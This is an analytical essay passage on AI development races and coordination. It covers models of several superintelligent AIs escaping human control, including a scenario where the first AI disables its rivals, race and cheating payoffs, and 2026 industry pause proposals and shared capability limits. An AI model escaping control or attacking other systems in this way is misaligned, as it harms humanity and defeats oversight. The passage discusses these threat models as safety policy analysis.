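A similar question arises about AI systems that escape human control and pursue their own goals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each superintelligent AI has a 10 per cent chance of being *aligned*, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one AI defeats all others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will be aligned, and people might be able to form coalitions with them, as small countries do with larger ones. The two philosophers therefore think that several AIs would probably be safer than one, unless the AIs were likely to fight long wars that killed or injured people.

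*Intelligence Rising* assumes nearly the opposite, that one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. The disagreement is about whether a few good AIs can protect us from the bad ones. If each of ten independent systems has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. The second probability is more relevant if AI makes it much easier to attack than to defend, for instance by designing new diseases.

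The ten systems would probably not be independent either. Frontier developers use similar data and training methods, so a mistake that makes one system dangerous could easily affect the others. In the extreme case, either all ten would be aligned or none would, and the chance of having even one aligned system would fall back to 10 per cent. Racing could also lower each system's chance of being aligned. If three hurried developers each have a 10 per cent chance of building an aligned system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent, less than if a single careful developer had a 50 per cent chance.

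Close developers also don't guarantee that several AIs will survive. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AI tries to disable all others as soon as it can. It succeeds if

A < L + D

where A is the time it needs to prepare an attack, L is how far the second AI lags behind it, and D is the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes three and the lag is 15, the second AI survives. If the lag is 90 days, it survives only if an attack takes at least 93. A lead of three months, which is short by historical standards, would therefore be very long if an AI could prepare an attack within a week.

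This probably overstates the danger to the second developer, because in the model nobody starts preparing a defence until the second AI is ready. In reality, developers and governments could use their existing AI to fix security flaws beforehand. But attackers may have an advantage in cyberattacks, since they need to find only one flaw the defender has missed.

### Why close rivals find it easier to agree and to cheat

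The safest option may be for the developers to stay separate but agree to slow down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two equal teams gain the most from such an agreement. Suppose again that e is 0.5. Without an agreement, both teams drop all precautions, disaster is certain, and each team's expected payoff is 0. If both agree to complete safety and are equally likely to win, each team's expected payoff is 0.75. If one team is 0.3 ahead, an agreement raises the leader's expected payoff only from 0.6 to 1, and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.5.

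But equal teams can also cheat more easily. If both have promised complete safety, either can be sure of winning by cutting its safety level from 1 to 0.99, which raises its payoff from 0.75 to 0.99. An inspector would have trouble noticing such a small change. When one team is 0.3 ahead, only the runner-up has a reason to cheat, and it would have to drop almost a third of its precautions.

Each additional party makes an agreement less likely to hold. If each has a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, a two-party agreement has an 81 per cent chance of holding and a six-party agreement 53 per cent.

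Leaving developers out also limits how much time an agreement can gain. If a leader that is three months ahead stops for a year, it delays the technology by only three months, because the runner-up gets there first. To gain six months, the agreement must include every developer less than six months behind. On public tests in August 2026, eight developers in two countries were within about six months of the front. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI alone would have gained about four months at most.

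This calculation assumes that the others continue at full speed. If followers depend heavily on distilling the leaders' models, they will slow down when the leaders stop releasing new ones. A pause by two or three companies could then gain much more time.

### Promises and proposals so far

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. The typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This would turn the project's closest rival into a helper, which is the kind of merger that Armstrong and colleagues recommend.

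The promise probably no longer means much. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list of the company's principles, leaves the promise out, as Euronews (2026) noted. Altman writes only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. He also pledges to explain when and why OpenAI's principles change, but doesn't say that the company has withdrawn the Charter's promise.

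The promise would be hard to apply to close rivals in any case, because it suits a situation in which one project is clearly about to win. If OpenAI and Anthropic were weeks apart and each had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, either could reasonably believe that it was ahead and that the other should assist. OpenAI would also have to judge whether its main competitor was safety-conscious enough to deserve its help.

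The leading companies became more interested in slowing down together in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to do so, and Altman quickly supported it. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, OpenAI then revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the two closest rivals soon dropped a plan to test each other's models after it had reached the contract stage.

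Competition law is another obstacle. Some legal experts think a coordinated pause could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Amodei wants the US government to enable cooperation, for instance by issuing waivers, and two senators have introduced a bill with exemptions for AI safety work. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, the head of the smaller AI company Cohere, called the idea "a cartel by another name". Gomez has a stake in this, but so do the large companies, since a pause would protect them from competition as well as protecting the public from accidents. OpenAI's head of policy doesn't expect to need a waiver and compares the cooperation to airlines sharing safety information.

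On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

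OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 predicts the next piece of text about as well as someone guessing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. He published OpenAI's own figures while admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

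Four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects to a limit based on perplexity, which covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A developer could stay below the limit and still make its model much more capable. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning.

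Kaplan is probably right about this. Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, and they more than doubled the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index. A limit on perplexity in 2024 could have missed much of that improvement. Adding other measures would help, but developers could disagree about each new one.

Shared limits would also bring rivals closer together. Suppose the leader reaches a limit in January, the runner-up reaches it in May, and neither has adequate safeguards until July. Both then continue from the same point, and the leader has lost its four-month lead. A developer with a close rival has a smaller lead to lose, which may be one reason the proposals came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But once the rivals pass the last limit, they would be in the position that Armstrong and colleagues consider most dangerous, with equal capabilities and full knowledge of each other's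 progress.

Outside inspectors could reduce this problem by checking developers' compliance without revealing the details to competitors. Anthropic announced in September that it planned to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. METR now works inside both leading companies, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The same organisation could therefore check both sides of an agreement, although both companies can remove some information from its reports.

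The broadest agreement so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even if the signatories had agreed to stop at some level of capability, Google would have had little catching up to do, because one of its models had led Artificial Analysis's index less than two weeks earlier.
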